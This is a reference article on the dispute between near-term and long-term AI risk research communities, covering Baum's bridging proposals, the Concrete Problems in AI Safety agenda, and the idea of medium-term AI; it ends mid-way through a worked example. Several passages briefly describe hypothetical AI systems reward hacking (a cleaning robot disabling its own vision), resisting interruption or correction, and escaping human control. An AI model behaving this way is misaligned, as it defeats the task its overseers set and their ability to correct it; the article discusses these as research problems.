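# Medium-term AI and attempts to bridge the near-term and long-term AI risk communities

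## The two communities and their dispute

Since the mid-2010s, people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have worked in two loosely defined communities. The near-term community prioritizes harms from AI that already exists or that companies and governments are about to deploy. The long-term community prioritizes risks from future AI much more capable than present systems, including human extinction. Members of each have often treated the other as a rival for money, public attention and influence over government. Between 2016 and 2021, several researchers published proposals for ending this rivalry, or at least working around it. One proposal was to study "medium-term AI", which is more advanced than present systems but short of human-level general intelligence, because it matters to both communities.

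A standard near-term case is the software that US judges consult to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *There Is a Blind Spot in AI Research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016) cites an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged mistakenly by the algorithms. An auditor can measure this error by comparing each prediction with what the defendant went on to do. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) lists data privacy, accidents with self-driving cars and the ethics of autonomous weapons as other common near-term topics, and names the AI Now Institute as a group that focuses on near-term work.

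The standard long-term case is a system that escapes human control, which requires no malice. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) illustrates the underlying mistake with a robot vacuum cleaner. A designer tells the robot to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot, which can empty its own container, repeatedly dumps and cleans up the same dirt. The owner of a vacuum cleaner would notice and change the instruction, but the long-term worry is that nobody may be able to correct the same mistake in a system more intelligent than its designers. Much of this work has been done at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation founded in 2014.

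Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, calls the two groups "presentists", who hold that attention should go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who hold that it should go to the potential for radically transformative long-term AI. These positions compete only if attention is scarce, and much of the dispute has been about whether it is.

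### How the dispute sharpened, 2014 to 2017

The disagreement is older than the two communities. Baum traces the futurist side to early researchers such as I. J. Good, who warned in 1965 of machines that would improve themselves until they far exceeded human intelligence. When predictions of human-level AI failed, most of the field turned to narrow systems for particular tasks and came to find grand forecasts embarrassing. Two developments in the 2010s changed this. Deep learning, a method that trains large neural networks on data, began to produce commercial applications, which raised immediate concerns and made the old forecasts look less fanciful. Then in 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines far more intelligent than humans could cause a catastrophe.

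According to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015 that led to an open letter, and on 15 January Elon Musk announced $10 million in research grants to carry out the letter's aims. The letter was conciliatory. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and in an accompanying document Russell and colleagues set out short-term and long-term priorities side by side. The short-term priorities included unemployment, privacy, liability for self-driving cars and the possibility that automation would widen disparities of race, class and gender. For the long-term priorities, they asked readers to accept only that the probability of human-level AI was not negligible, and compared the research to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire.

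In *Why 'Deep Learning' Is a Mandate for Humans, Not Just Machines*, Garling (2015) asked Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, for the most valid reason to worry about destructive AI. Ng replied that he did not worry about it for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation there might be a problem in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody has set foot on the planet yet, so nobody can do useful work on it now. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016, where he also predicted that AI would replace jobs within a couple of years and suggested a basic income or paying people to study.

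The remark is an argument about tractability, although it is usually repeated as a joke about distant dates. Members of the long-term community had an answer to it. In 2016 Bostrom sent the White House a list of four "shovel ready" research topics, which MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces: how to supervise a system when human feedback is sparse, how to keep a system from resisting interruption, how to stop it from satisfying its instructions in destructive ways, and how to have it learn what its users want. Researchers could begin work on such topics in 2016, although it was uncertain whether that work would carry over to far more capable machines.

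In June 2016, Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, called the warnings about superintelligence "hand-wringing" and "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" in a New York Times op-ed, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. The warnings had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, she wrote, while engineers were building sexism and racism into systems that sort people. She added that the loudest voices in the debate were affluent white men, for whom a superior machine was perhaps the biggest threat, but for people who already faced bias, "the threats are here". While Ng had asked what researchers could usefully do, Crawford asked whose dangers counted, a question that forecasts of machine capability could not settle.

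Crawford developed the distraction claim more fully in an article with Calo that October. They argued that hospitals, courts and lenders were already using AI without an agreed method for assessing its sustained effects on people. One of their cases is a system for predicting which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It advised doctors to send asthmatics home despite their high risk, because the hospital had always moved such patients straight to intensive care and they seldom appeared in the records of people needing further treatment. Crawford and Calo classed superintelligence with the trolley problem, the old puzzle about whom a runaway vehicle should hit, as a thought experiment that had come to dominate public debate. They called thought experiments valuable, so their objection was to how much attention these received. The article makes a strong case about the harms but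 a weaker one about the distraction, since it does not measure the attention or money that long-term fears had taken from anything else. Researchers tested that claim only years later.

Crawford and Calo helped organise four White House workshops on AI between May and July 2016, where speakers made many of these arguments. Conn (2016), in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, reported that many speakers at the first two events urged a focus on short-term concerns. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, opened the series by arguing that there would be ample time to deal with general AI later and that jobs and privacy should come first. When questioned, he conceded that increasingly complex software would behave in unexpected ways, a concern close to the long-term community's.

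Etzioni then tried to settle the dispute with a one-question survey. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked 193 of its fellows on his behalf when "we" would achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years and 25 percent chose never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

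Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni's survey had not asked about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was surprised to be counted among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell observed that Etzioni's figures would also have supported the headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence inevitable. As Bostrom states in his book, his case does not depend on an early date. Bostrom had also asked leading researchers about the threat, and more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out badly for humanity.

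They were plainly right about the survey, because a question about when something will arrive cannot show whether it will be dangerous. Their reply was weaker against Etzioni's argument at the White House that there would be time to prepare later. They answered it with comparisons to climate change and to Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The Rutherford story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about timing, but not how early useful preparation can start. Prunkl and Whittlestone, looking back on the exchange, trace the real disagreement to that question of when to start, because the two sides differed on how important and how tractable they thought present work on the problem was. They blame the idea of two opposed camps for leading people like Etzioni and Bostrom to make unfounded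 assumptions about each other. Etzioni's response was mostly friendly. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and left the remaining disagreements for time to settle.

In the White House report that followed the workshops, a committee of the National Science and Technology Council took the near-term side, but in a way the long-term side could accept. It judged that concerns about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy, because the right policies for the near to medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. Those policies were to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities. MIRI, an organisation that exists because of the long-term worry, called the result "very promising". The committee made this bridging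 argument before anyone had published a proposal under that description, but it asserted that the policies coincide without working through cases in which they might not.

### The roots of each view

By 2017, when Baum was writing his paper, he thought the division had intensified, and he wanted to know why two groups with so much in common argued so bitterly. His account is an informed sketch based on reading both factions' work, observing them and talking to them, and he presents no survey to support it.

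Baum finds two separate motives among futurists. Some have an intellectual ambition to build general intelligence, which a small minority of AI researchers kept alive while the rest of the field worked on narrow tasks. They hold that general intelligence differs in kind from narrow competence and needs its own research, and they will accept work of little immediate use in order to pursue it. Others start from ethics. If all human lives count equally, then future lives arguably count too, and there could be far more of them than there are people alive now. Anything that might end or redirect civilisation therefore matters enormously, even at a low probability. AI matters to this second group only because it might have such an effect, and they weigh it against nuclear war and global warming more than against biased software. Baum says that any nonzero probability is enough for people who think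 this way, a more extreme position than the "non-negligible" one that Russell and colleagues defended.

According to Baum, presentists want to work on actual systems and avoid speculation. Concern for respectability is a major reason. Cycles of hype and disillusionment had taught AI researchers to fear grand predictions, and Baum quotes the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson on the worry that speculative work would "risk losing our respectability". Scientific norms also discourage work on long-term AI. The US National Science Foundation, for example, judges proposals on intellectual merit and broader impacts, and scientists often give the impacts less weight. Research on long-term AI is hard to test, so it scores poorly on merit, and its possible importance to society does not make up for that. Researchers who do take up social questions find that politicians and the public also prefer problems that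 are already urgent.

This fits Ng well and Crawford rather badly. She argued that certain people were suffering an injustice now and that influential people were looking elsewhere, which had nothing to do with respectability or the norms of computer science. Prunkl and Whittlestone allow for this better in their list of reasons for working on current AI. A person may think that people alive today have the stronger claim, that advanced AI is too remote to predict, or that present problems are as high-stakes as any to come. Baum does notice an irony in the moral side of the dispute, which is that the principle that all people count equally makes racial bias in sentencing wrong but also leads some futurists to pass over that bias in favour of the far larger number of people who may live later.

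### What the labels leave out

Baum warns that his division is a generalisation and that some experts accept both claims. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015 supports his caveat, since Etzioni and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, signed it alongside Bostrom, Russell and the MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Stephen Smith, who wrote the AAAI's submission to the White House, said that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence, but in the same document he called urgently for a new discipline of AI safety engineering and asked whether government should limit the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings. The open letter included both communities' topics, but signing it did not require agreement on how much attention each deserved, and the two sides still quarrelled in 2016.

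The names also changed, with "near-term and long-term" largely giving way to "AI ethics" and "AI safety", which were the usual terms by the public quarrels of 2023. In 2020 the terms were still unsettled. Prunkl and Whittlestone used "AI ethics and society" for the whole field, including superintelligence, while *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda concerned with human extinction, argued that "AI safety" should cover any safety issue from the use of AI, large or small. By December 2025, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treated a schism between safety and ethics as an established fact and described it partly as a difference of method, with safety researchers attacking a system to provoke catastrophic failures and ethics researchers auditing it in its social setting to uncover bias.

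One advantage of the newer labels is that "safety" describes a researcher who expects dangerous AI within a few years better than "long-term" does. But the newer labels do not correspond exactly to the older ones. Studying self-driving car crashes is safety work on a near-term problem, and what we owe to future generations is an ethical question about the long term.

### Routes to a bridge

The authors who tried to reconcile the communities took four routes:

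- Regroup around shared aims, so that everyone who cares about AI's effects on society stands together, whichever effects they care about most.
- Find a shared period, between present systems and human-level AI, that gives both communities reason to study it.
- Dissolve the distinction, by describing research in more exact terms than "near-term" and "long-term".
- Agree on measures only, such as a particular policy or safeguard, and leave the reasons for it in dispute.

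## Regrouping around concern for society

Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, proposed the first of these routes. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that October, Baum (2016) argued that nobody had to choose between addressing near-term and long-term threats, because some actions would reduce both. He named three: changing the norms of AI research, doing technical work on safer systems, and writing government policy. His 2018 paper kept these measures and added a new way of dividing the field that would put many of the people then quarrelling on the same side.

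### Near-term reasons to act on distant risks

The strategy came from Baum's earlier work on catastrophes in general. In *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, Baum (2015) agreed that people should prevent catastrophes for the sake of the far future, but doubted that this argument would motivate many of them. He cites a study that found people discount lives saved a century from now at 8 percent a year, which makes one life saved today worth about 2,200 lives saved in a hundred years. Baum inferred that people would give almost no weight to lives thousands or millions of years from now.

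Baum therefore looked for other reasons to do the same things, and borrowed two ideas. Climate researchers call gains unrelated to the main goal "co-benefits", such as the money an efficient building saves its owner while cutting emissions. Disaster planners call fitting a precaution into something people already do "mainstreaming", such as adding storm surge protection to a town's ordinary planning. For AI, Baum suggested that worries about other technologies could motivate general rules that would also cover dangerous AI. He also thought an AI designed to be "friendly" to humanity might appeal to people who don't fear AI, since it could help with other social problems.

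After reviewing eight categories of risk, from pandemics to physics experiments, Baum judged that people could probably reduce a large majority of the total risk without appealing to the far future. He had not calculated this, and he listed such a calculation among the priorities for further research. One exception that matters for AI is giving up a dangerous technology. This also means giving up its benefits, and Baum thought that sometimes only the far future could justify that sacrifice. Co-benefits are much better at winning support for precautions that require little sacrifice than for those that require a lot.

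### Societalists and intellectualists

In 2018 Baum applied this strategy to AI by asking why people develop it. He called those who want to develop AI for its intellectual merit "intellectualists" and those who want to develop it for its effects on society "societalists". Each of the old factions includes both types. A futurist who pursues general intelligence because it would be a grand achievement is an intellectualist, and so is a presentist who wants better speech recognition and considers the consequences someone else's responsibility. Crawford and Bostrom both count as societalists. Baum expected societalists to keep disagreeing about which effects mattered most, but he considered this normal politics, which people can manage through compromise.

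To show what the new dispute would sound like, Baum rewrote a passage from Crawford's op-ed. In his version, "intellectual triumphalism", rather than warnings about superintelligence, distracts people from both discrimination and a possible existential threat. People on either side could endorse the new passage, but only because it drops her complaint about the money and attention going to one kind of fear. In it, he instead criticises people who have no such fears at all.

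There may also have been few committed intellectualists. In August 2016 Baum interviewed Dario Amodei, a safety researcher who had just moved from Google to OpenAI, for a podcast that Conn introduced and published (*Transcript*, 2016). Baum asked whether anyone had told him that researchers should build more capable systems and not worry about safety. Amodei said he had never met such a person. His colleagues disagreed about whether to work on fairness, economic effects or accidents, but they agreed that all of these problems were worth preventing. Baum then suggested that indifference was the bigger obstacle, and recalled fellow engineers who had listened to him politely and told him to get back to work. Amodei was not much troubled by this either. He replied that research is specialised, and that a large part of the field could ignore social effects as long as enough other people studied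 them. His account suggests a division of labour rather than an opposing faction.

The intellectualist is also an academic type. Baum based it on the traditional norms of computer science, but a company that rushes out a product to beat a competitor is not acting for intellectual merit, and it will usually claim to be benefiting society. Baum was aware of commercial pressure, and complained in the *Bulletin* that private-sector salaries kept experts out of government and that libertarian ideology in the technology industry discouraged regulation. But he treated both as obstacles to good policy and left profit out of his account of why people build AI.

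That omission became more serious as companies took over the development of the most advanced systems. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, wrote that major AI companies were purportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. Such a company has taken up one societalist cause and dropped another. Amodei went on to lead Anthropic, an AI company and public benefit corporation. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, he discussed how problems with current systems relate to long-term safety. Judging by his stated motives, he is a societalist. Baum allows societalists to build advanced AI, so his division doesn't help decide whether a well-intentioned company should race to do so.

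### Changing what researchers consider normal

Baum's first measure is to make concern for society a norm of AI research, which would be quicker than persuading researchers one at a time. In the podcast he repeated Stuart Russell's point that civil engineers do not talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", but just call it building bridges. Baum advised starting with discrimination, military robots and self-driving cars, because researchers who dislike speculation are easier to persuade on these issues.

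Baum gave two reasons why norms about near-term AI would also help with long-term AI. The first is that norms last. What is now long-term AI may one day be near-term, and researchers used to considering the social effects of their work would then consider the effects of the more advanced systems too. The second is that people who care about society tend to think about ethics, and some of them will come to care about future generations. He says many futurists came to their views this way, but gives no figures.

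The argument that a norm of caring about society would last rests on a comparison with norms against slavery, racism and sexism. Those norms condemn particular practices and have legal support. A general norm of caring about society is much vaguer, and could last for decades without leading anyone to study how an AI system might escape control. Also, under this mechanism, researchers turn to advanced AI once it has become near-term, which many in the long-term community fear would be too late.

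Some evidence suggests that attitudes did shift. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, found that 68 percent wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, compared with 47 percent in a similar survey in 2016. The 2021 survey defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operator's intentions. According to the paper, differing definitions may explain the rise. Respondents could also want more safety research without intending to do any themselves.

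Baum's second mechanism makes the bargain look uneven. He calls it a win for both sides, since near-term work gains recruits and some of them then join the long-term side. But he describes no process that would lead someone worried about extinction to care more about biased sentencing. He also says that people who adopt the long-term ethical view see the "merely near-term" as trivial in comparison, so the near-term side could lose some of the people it had gained. Baum is open about the plan, and the near-term side would get something substantial from it, because the joint effort would mostly emphasise near-term issues. Still, anyone who shared Crawford's view that long-term fears already took too much attention would have little reason to welcome a plan that aims to spread them.

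### Technical problems common to weak and powerful systems

For the second measure Baum had a ready example. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out a research agenda on accidents, which they define as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of AI systems. They illustrate its five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

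- **Side effects.** The robot earns a reward only for moving a box across the room, so it knocks over a vase that stands in the way.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot cannot ask people about every object it might throw away, so it has to learn from a few answers what they would want to keep.
- **Safe exploration.** While trying out ways of mopping, the robot puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
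- **Distributional shift.** After learning its job on factory floors, the robot uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

The vase example shows why such problems are difficult even for a simple machine. A designer could penalise the robot for any difference between the room's present and initial states, but the robot would then also resist changes made by other people. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That fails when doing nothing is dangerous, for example when the robot is already carrying a heavy box.

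Distributional shift comes closest to the near-term community's concerns. In the podcast, Amodei used it to explain why a Google photo application had labelled people of colour as gorillas. He said that much of the training data showed white people, and that the software gave confident labels to faces unlike those it had learned from. One standard correction weights each training example *x* by *p\**(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), where *p*₀(*x*) is the probability of such an example in training and *p\**(*x*) is its probability in use. This assumes that the right label for a given input stays the same. It also works badly when a group is almost absent from the training data, because a few examples then receive very large weights, which makes the estimate unreliable. The software therefore needs some way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

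Amodei thought that the long-term community's scenarios mostly involved the same problems in a far more powerful system. He reported praise from both sides, including Etzioni's comment in the press that "These are the right people asking the right questions." A year later, *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) summarised Amodei's view that the most valuable safety research also helps substantially to solve today's problems.

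Baum concluded that all societalists could support the agenda, whichever period concerned them. His evidence was thin, consisting largely of Amodei's own account of how people had received his paper. Amodei was also more cautious about the long term than Baum's use of him suggests. He said he hoped that work on present problems would "start to shed light on the longer-term issues", which leaves open whether a remedy that works on a cleaning robot would work on a system more intelligent than its designers. The paper also lists privacy and fairness as related topics outside its subject, so the agenda covers only part of what the near-term community studies.

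### The agenda and deployed systems

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024), two researchers at the AI Now Institute, took three of the agenda's five problems and looked for real failures that fit each description. The short workshop paper is older than its date suggests, since its references stop in 2020.

Their example for safe exploration was self-driving cars, which companies test and improve on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. This resembles a technical problem that safety researchers call "absent supervision", but Uber's managers could already review operators' behaviour afterwards. They "rarely did so", according to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which blamed an inadequate safety culture. The driver in the fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida,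 in May 2016 could have overridden Autopilot at any time, but the board found that he had relied on it too heavily and had not understood its limits. In both cases, people failed to use an existing safety feature that a technical researcher might have recommended.

Raji and Dobbe cite a privacy lawsuit against Netflix as an example of a side effect. The lawsuit concerned the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's recommendations that exposed subscribers' records. Netflix's interest in accurate recommendations conflicted with its subscribers' interest in privacy, and they doubt that Netflix would have backed down without a law protecting video records. They add that some harms occur before a system does anything, such as the exploitation of poorly paid workers who label disturbing images.

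For scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe describe a cancer-treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws kept the developers from using patient records, so they relied on medical guidelines and journal articles, and the resulting advice was often too general to help doctors. Raji and Dobbe also say the programme closed partly because the system failed to adapt to a new cancer drug. They date the drug to 2018 but cite a 2017 article for the closure, so this account cannot be right.

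Raji and Dobbe chose these cases to illustrate an argument, so the cases do not show how often accidents have organisational causes. The Netflix case also falls outside the definition of an accident in *Concrete Problems*, which concerns harm that the designer did not expect. But that is a reason to doubt Baum's claim that the agenda suits everyone. A better method for detecting unfamiliar inputs will not make managers check on their drivers or give subscribers any power over a company that profits from their data. Without rejecting the technical work, Raji and Dobbe want researchers to derive safety problems from real deployments and to involve the people a system affects. Dobbe (2025) later made a similar complaint about the International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*.

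### What 383 safety papers study

A systematic review gives a broader view of the technical overlap than any single agenda can. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined whether AI safety research is mainly about existential risk, as public debate often implies. On 1 November 2023 they searched two academic databases for papers that combined a term for AI, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage in a system's life. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems*. After they removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to a very specific use, 383 remained.

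They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled data or corrupted images. Lack of monitoring came second and included research on explaining the decisions of opaque models. Misspecified systems, lack of control, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks and changing data came next. "Undesirable behaviour" came last. It included work on systems that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and the papers that discuss existential risk directly.

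Several of these categories closely match the problems in *Concrete Problems*, and most of the work applies to existing systems. The review therefore supports Baum's view that a person can do useful safety research without any interest in the distant future. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also argue that equating safety with existential risk excludes researchers who have other motives, and may create resistance to safety measures among people who reject the forecasts. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh recommended continuing to consider catastrophes while emphasising risks that engineers can already measure and reduce. This resembles Baum's advice to emphasise the near term, but without his hope of persuading people to take up long-term concerns.

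The ranking of risks does not measure what the long-term community works on. A search for "robust" will find many papers about noisy data by researchers who may never have considered themselves part of AI safety. The databases also leave out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much long-term research appears, and the review includes preprints only if the citation search found them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps.

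The search also omitted the terms "fairness", "bias" and "ethics", so although its results show how varied safety research is, they cannot show how much of it overlaps with the work of ethics researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* suggests one likely area of overlap, between the ethics community's work on transparency and the safety community's work on interpretability, since both deal with opaque models.

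### Policy for both periods

Baum's third measure builds on his observation that governments prefer near-term problems. He thought that working on these would prepare them for later ones. Self-driving cars and military robots had already led legal scholars to learn some technical details of AI, and new rules would create demand for experts inside government. He cited as models the fellowships through which the American Association for the Advancement of Science and IEEE-USA, an engineers' organisation, place specialists in government, and also called for permanent posts. He admitted that industry salaries would make recruitment difficult, but hoped that strong societalist norms would persuade some experts to accept less money.

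This is the most convincing part of Baum's proposal, because a government needs people who understand AI whichever risks it decides to address. It also does not require anyone to change their views. Its weak point is that it relies on norms to compete with salaries, and Baum offers no evidence that they can.

He also wanted policies that would remain useful as the technology changed. Some of these would set up lasting institutions to govern AI. Others would use general wording, an approach he took from the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses. His example is a rule to "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society". Such a rule could outlast any particular technology, but someone would still have to decide what is beneficial. A regulator who prioritized preventing discrimination and one who prioritized preventing extinction could apply the same rule and choose different designs, so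 regulators would have to settle the original dispute.

The US government later tried a similarly broad approach. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes how Executive Order 14110 treated civil rights, job disruption, biosecurity and the monitoring of foreign actors' model training as parts of a single concern with safety. Such a broad term lets groups with different priorities support the same document. But this breadth did not protect the order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

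In 2018 Baum concentrated on measures that required neither side to give anything up. He did not discuss slowing or stopping the development of advanced AI, although he had written in a 2015 paper that sometimes only the far future could justify relinquishing a technology. Societalists who agreed on everything in his proposal could still disagree about whether to slow or stop that development.

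## Medium-term AI as common ground

Baum's 2018 plan depended on measures that would help with both present and distant AI. In 2020 he tried a different approach and looked for a period that both communities would have reason to study. He took the idea from four scholars at the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had written about such a period in 2019 but were not trying to reconcile the two communities.

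### The neglected middle range

In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (2019), Parson, Re and colleagues sorted most writing on the effects of AI into two clusters. The larger cluster dealt with how existing law and policy should handle systems already in use or soon to be. The smaller one dealt with whether superintelligent machines could threaten human survival. Journalists gave superintelligence much more attention than scholars did. Few people studied effects larger than those of a biased algorithm but less extreme than extinction.

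Parson and colleagues attribute this pattern largely to habit, since researchers tend to pick problems that suit their discipline. They chose the middle range partly for convenience too, because it suited their experience with energy, environmental and cybersecurity law and fewer researchers were working on it. The paper also gives a better reason, drawn from research on earlier technologies. Nobody knows a new technology's effects well enough to control them, and by the time the effects are clear, people who profit from the technology will resist control. Parson and colleagues call this a real tension, though not an absolute one. If they are right, it makes sense to study large effects before businesses depend on them.

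To separate the middle range from the near term, they looked at whose decisions AI changes. Present systems help with, or take over, decisions that identifiable people and organisations already make, such as drivers, pharmacists, companies and courts. Parson and colleagues consider this an accident of what companies can sell today. In the middle range, AI works on a larger scale, which can change things in several ways:

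- It does a familiar job so widely that the job itself changes, for example by taking power away from the people who used to do it.
- It controls an outcome that no single actor now controls, such as the result of a market.
- It does something that nobody does at present, because no person or institution could conceive of it or carry it out.

Human control separates medium-term AI from long-term AI. Medium-term AI is "not self-directed or independently volitional", and people still largely decide how to develop and deploy it. Parson and colleagues concede that the extent of control may be ambiguous in practice, and insist that AI under human control could still transform a society.

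The first example is AI that coordinates economic activity on a larger scale than any company does today. A manager decides what one firm produces, while an industry's total output results from many separate decisions. If one system coordinated the whole industry, a person could choose that total, and the public could reasonably ask who had chosen it. Competition law and company law both assume separate firms, so the answer would not be obvious from either.

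Governments could also use AI to make legislative, executive, administrative, judicial and electoral decisions. Small-scale uses already existed in 2019. Near-term researchers ask whether software that scores defendants is biased against black people. A medium-term question is what the right to a hearing means once software makes a large share of a court's decisions.

Finally, AI could influence people much more effectively than the targeted political messages of 2016 did. Parson and colleagues imagine uses ranging from encouraging healthier habits to founding new religions, and cite another report's warning about "robust totalitarianism". This example is the most likely to interest both communities, because manipulation is already a near-term concern and a regime that could make its citizens permanently docile might last long enough to worry people who think about the far future.

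Such examples show that there is something to study in the medium term, but not how likely any of it is. Parson and colleagues admit that work on future effects is speculative. They propose to make it more rigorous by studying the people and organisations that decide to build and deploy AI, along with their interests and the constraints on them. The seven papers they introduce came out of a workshop in May 2018 and stay fairly close to familiar topics. One uses game theory to study how autonomous weapons affect international crises, and another draws lessons from the political conflict over genetically modified organisms in the United States and the European Union.

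The complaint about neglect has persisted. In 2026, Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* observed that people had ambitious and concrete plans for building more capable systems and aligning them with human values, but said little about how to prepare society to absorb them.

### What "near" and "long" measure

In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum (2020) agreed that the medium term was important and neglected, and also saw it as possible common ground for the near-term and long-term communities. Prunkl and Whittlestone touched on medium-term impacts the same year, but Baum knew of only two publications devoted to the subject, both by Parson and his collaborators.

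He first distinguished six things that "near-term" and "long-term" can refer to: calendar dates, how feasible a kind of AI is, how certain people are that somebody can build it, how capable it is, how much it affects the world, and how urgent its problems are. These often, but not always, go together. For example, the US Air Force plans to fly the B-52H bomber, built in the 1960s, through the 2050s. If it installed a present-day AI program in the aircraft and never replaced it, the program would be near-term in feasibility but would still be running three decades later.

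Baum compares the impact of each period's AI on the society of its own time, and supposes that this impact grows from one period to the next. Such comparisons are difficult because they depend on which people and effects are counted. Someone who believes that only people alive today matter morally would rank near-term AI highest. Counting lasting effects would also give near-term AI more weight, because it can influence every later period.

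The two communities tend to measure along different dimensions. Ng's remark about Mars concerned feasibility and certainty, and Calo stressed urgency. I. J. Good wrote about capability and its consequences. Etzioni was unusual in arguing from dates. Baum therefore chose a mixed pair of definitions, so that each community's favourite period would be defined in roughly its own terms:

- **Near-term AI** already exists, or developers are actively working on it and have a clear path to building and deploying it. It needs no major research breakthrough.
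- **Long-term AI** has at least human-level general intelligence.

Medium-term AI falls between near-term and long-term AI, which in practice means AI that needs some breakthrough but still falls short of human-level general intelligence. Baum considered defining long-term AI by its transformative effects instead, which would have included narrow systems that cause mass unemployment. He decided against it because the AI of 2020 arguably met that definition already.

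He calls Parson and colleagues' definition reasonable for their purposes, but makes the minor objections that near-term AI arguably already operates on a large scale and that human-level AI would not necessarily escape human control. His own definition has a different weakness, which he acknowledges. The terms "clear" and "major" are matters of degree, so two engineers could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether its path to deployment is clear.

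### The hypothesis and continuity

According to Baum's medium-term AI hypothesis, there is an intermediate period in which AI and the social issues around it are important from both communities' perspectives. Otherwise, the medium term would be a "dead zone", too uncertain to interest people who care about the present and too insignificant to interest people who care about the long term.

The hypothesis has an empirical form, about what members of the two communities think or would think after some reflection, and a normative form, about what they ought to think given their values. Baum says the empirical form ultimately matters more, because common ground is useful only if people actually accept it. He still argues mainly for the normative form, because testing the empirical one would have required consulting members of both communities.

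Baum's argument depends on continuity, meaning how little AI and its social issues change between now and the arrival of human-level AI. Technical or social continuity could give both communities a reason to care about medium-term AI. If medium-term systems resemble present ones and also lead to human-level AI, both communities have reason to study those systems. Baum's main example of social continuity is autonomous weapons. A central near-term question about these weapons is whether they can tell enemy soldiers from civilians. Baum wrote that present systems could not do this adequately but medium-term ones might. The same weapons could also start an arms race that continued until human-level AI, which would give researchers worried about extinction their own reason to study them.

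Baum left the section on medium-term techniques as a placeholder because computer science was not his field. This serious gap meant he could assess only the social half of the argument. Social continuity also has to be shown one issue at a time. Baum notes that the weapons example does not imply anything about racial bias or transport.

The length of the medium term matters because more tends to change over a longer period. Baum allows for an exception in which AI needs only one more breakthrough, and little else changes in the decades before it arrives. But he thinks a long medium term would more probably contain a large dead zone. He remarks that if human-level AI were 500 years away, people focused on the present would be unlikely to take an interest.

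### A worked example of overlap

Baum sketches the two possibilities as curves, with one community's interest falling over time while the other's rises. He gives no formula and says the shape of the curves has no particular basis. The numerical version below is this reference's own and uses invented numbers.

Let *t* be the number of years from now, and *T* the number of years until human-level AI arrives. Suppose that interest in the AI of year *t* is as follows:

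- near-term community: exp(−*t*/*a*)
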